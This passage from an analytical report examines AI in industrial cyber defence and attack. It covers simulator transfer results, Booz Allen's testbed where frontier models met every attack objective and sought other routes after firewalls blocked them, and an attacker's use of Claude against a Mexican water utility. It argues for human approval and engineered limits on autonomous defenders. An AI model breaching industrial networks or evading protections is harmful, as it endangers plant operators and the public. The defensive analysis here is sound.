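Hammar and colleagues gave their defender a much simpler job. At each step, the attacker either tries to compromise another server or waits, and the defender either recovers every compromised server or waits. They ran ten types of long intrusion on a digital twin with 64 virtual servers, and used measurements from these runs to set the alert statistics in their simulator, which narrows the virtualisation gap. On the twin, their method blocked a larger share of attack attempts than Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system, and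 served client requests at a higher rate.

This result supports calibrating a simulator on real measurements, but the model leaves out much of what went wrong in the Swedish test. In the model, recovery always succeeds and removes the attacker from every server. On the Swedish network, commands could fail, and Lore kept a foothold on a machine that the defender could neither see nor control.

The UK defence programme on autonomous resilient cyber defence has gone further in testing on physical equipment. One of its projects trained an agent in an abstract simulation, then ran it on a testbed with sensors, a small wheeled robot, servers and laptops. During a real attack, the agent blocked traffic between the offending and target machines at several stages, and the researchers judged its choices comparable to a human defender's. This shows that a learned policy can act on a physical system,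 but the published evidence consists only of example actions. It includes no loss figures and no tests against an attacker who adapts to the agent.

In another project in the programme, agents trained on one network of nine machines won 93.5 percent of the time on a differently arranged network of nine, compared with 94.4 percent for agents trained on that network. On a network of 50 machines, they won 88.4 percent of the time. The programme calls these results indicative. By 2024, the largest network its trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 machines.

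Attackers face a transfer problem too. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in CyberWheel and ran them in other simulators without retraining. They translated each simulator's observations and actions into a shared set of attack stages. In some tests, they also used a neural network to make the two simulators' observations look alike.

| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
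|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With translation alone, the attacker lost more than half its win rate when it moved from CyberWheel to NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues credit the neural network with reducing the drop by 70 percent. But the drop shrank because the network made the attacker worse in CyberWheel, and the attacker did no better in NetSecGame. The network did help in CyberBattleSim, where the attacker won all 20 games with it and none with translation alone.

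Saika and colleagues have not yet reported full results on emulated machines, but they found that transferred attackers and an attacker native to the emulated network used each type of action in similar proportions. An attacker can take the right kinds of action in the wrong order and achieve nothing, so these results don't yet show that an attacker trained in a simulator can break into a real network. They also don't cover defenders.

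### What is in use

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned when and how to respond by reinforcement learning, but they point out that automatic response is common. Many organisations use playbooks, which are written rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears, without waiting for a person.

The US Army may be moving in that direction on its office-type networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command is training AI agents for jobs such as network analysis. Its commander, Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still checks all their work and that the command will gradually give them more autonomy.

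A separate Army effort, Project Griffin, is meant to respond to threats without a person having to act immediately. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army received 108 proposals and planned to choose two companies, but has not decided which actions the agents may take. An official said that the Army's existing monitoring detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether automatic response would be safe, because it doesn't measure false alerts, and the Swedish defenders did most of their damage in response to those.

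### Frontier models on industrial equipment

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of testing frontier AI models on an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant. The testbed had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models met all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

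The models received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. They changed methods after failures. When altering the wrong version of an operator display had no effect, one model found the version in use and took over the control-room screens. It also found a gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Through that gateway, an attacker could send commands to the controllers and show operators false readings at the same time.

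InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that firewalls and network separation delayed or stopped some actions, and that a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one test. In other cases, the AI models looked for another route. Booz Allen describes the findings as preliminary.

A person approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the models were not fully autonomous, and the 16 minutes don't cleanly measure how fast an unsupervised attacker would be. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, adds that the company chose both the objectives and the environment, and that the results need independent replication. The tests also used fixed protections, so they don't show how well a learned defender would have responded.

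Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the findings. *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, a page about its security services for industrial clients, advertises the company's lab in Chantilly, Virginia, where the tests took place. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company also sells a product that plants false cues to mislead AI attackers, and that such measures cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests. Trident's attackers learned to give up on suspicious machines, so that figure might not hold against an attacker who had practised against the product.

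Evidence from other organisations also supports this but is more limited. The AI company Anthropic describes a critical-infrastructure simulation from summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is no longer its most advanced model. When a supplied tool failed to get past a Windows security feature, the model used a different known method. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, built an agent on Claude that reconstructs reported attacks so defenders can test and update their protections.

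More government testing is likely. The U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating language models and AI agents in power systems and other industrial settings, in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

### The Mexican water utility

A real intrusion shows how useful AI already is to attackers and where it still falls short. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion. According to its *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the results.

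The attacker had not originally aimed to reach industrial equipment. Claude found a server linking the office network to the industrial systems, identified it as important without guidance about industrial systems, and looked for a way in. It then ran a large automated password-guessing attack on the server, which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

Dragos has not observed AI compromising industrial systems autonomously, and it found no new industrial attack methods in this case. In its assessment, AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. Dragos recommends better monitoring of industrial networks and sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat seem serious, but it did report that this attack failed.

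AI-assisted activity against industrial controllers may have become more common since. Bureaucracy Times' *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (2026) relays an August warning from five US agencies that AI-generated scripts are probing Siemens controllers in critical infrastructure. Help Net Security reports recent attacks that disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

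### When the attacker's list of actions is open

A designer can justify the short, fixed list of attacker actions used in most simulations. The models in Booz Allen's tests mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, and Dragos saw only familiar methods. One "exploit" action in a simulator can represent many such methods if its chances of success and detection are realistic.

Those chances are hard to set when an attacker changes method after failing. Suppose any single method has a 20 percent chance of getting past a protection, and repeating a failed method never helps. An attacker with one method gets through 20 percent of the time, while one who can find five independent methods gets through 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A simulator calibrated on the first attacker would train the defender for a threat less than a third as likely to succeed as the second.

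In Alqithami's simulated factory, the attacker moves from cell to cell, which gives the defenders time to contain it. A shared gateway, like the one in Booz Allen's test, can expose every cell at once. The simulator's rules for how an attack spreads would then be wrong, even if its list of actions were complete. The gateway could also feed false readings to the defending agents.

Frontier models also adapt differently from attackers such as Trident's, which need long practice against one frozen defender. A frontier model has broad technical knowledge and can adjust within a single attack, so an operator can't rely on the attacker's lack of practice for protection. But the model may not have searched for the weaknesses of a particular learned policy. A serious test would need both kinds of attacker, and an attacker who lets a frontier model practise against a copy of the defence might combine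 their strengths.

The physical effects of an attack are easier to list than the methods an attacker might use. However an intruder reaches a pump, the pump can only start, stop, change speed or report false values. A designer can therefore model the loss or misuse of each device, including the simultaneous loss of everything behind one gateway, without predicting every exploit. The N-1 rule for power grids already works this way. This covers physical consequences well, but a defender that has to evict the intruder still needs a model of how the intruder moves through the network.

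### How much autonomy to allow

The main argument for full autonomy is speed. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports research for one of the company's own products in which a security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while an automated attacker took complete control of the network in six. Another argument is that some remote sites, ships and vehicles have no security staff at hand. But a learned defender can still be too slow. The defender of Mern and colleagues acts once an hour, so it would have only about a one-in-four chance of making any decision during a 16-minute attack.

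In the Swedish test, people caused far less disruption than the learned defenders, which is some evidence for requiring human approval. But those people had time to think, because Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals. They might do much worse against an attacker who needs only 16 minutes. Approval also protects a plant only if the person has time to check the advice and knows enough about the process to reject it.

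A middle option is to let a learned policy act by itself within engineered limits. The limits might let it block a remote login but not stop a pump. They might also cap its actions per hour and reject any that would take the process near a physical limit. Booz Allen's tests offer modest support for such limits, since the local-control setting stopped the remote motor start without any need to detect an attacker. The models also found other routes, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits in equipment that can't be reconfigured over the network.

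A simple calculation can help decide which actions to automate. Suppose an alert is real with probability q, and acting at once instead of waiting for approval prevents harm H if it is real. Suppose also that an unnecessary action does harm C, and that a person would approve the action in a real attack. Acting at once is better on average if

qH > (1 − q)C.

If 5 percent of alerts are real, an automatic action is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents on a real alert is more than 19 times the harm it causes on a false one. Blocking one remote login for ten minutes may easily meet this condition, but shutting down a furnace usually won't. An attacker can also lower the share of alerts that are real by setting off false ones, which is a reason to cap automatic actions even when each one looks worthwhile.

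Official guidance leans towards human oversight and engineered limits. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and foreign partner agencies issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, under which operators should test AI systems, keep people overseeing them and make sure they can fail safely. NIST's guide to industrial security is not specific to AI, but its rules on safety and testing updates apply naturally to a learned defender. Each retrained policy would count as an update, so a defender that keeps learning on a live plant would be hard to reconcile with NIST's advice.

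These requirements slow down deployment and adaptation, which is a disadvantage against attackers who can rewrite their tools within hours. For a plant, the best compromise for now is probably to automate a few quick, reversible actions and leave shutdowns and process changes to people or conventional safety systems. Operators can also strengthen the defense with measures that don't involve machine learning. Booz Allen's recommendations include stricter network separation, no default passwords, and tested backups of controller programs, all of which would help against both scripted attackers and frontier models.
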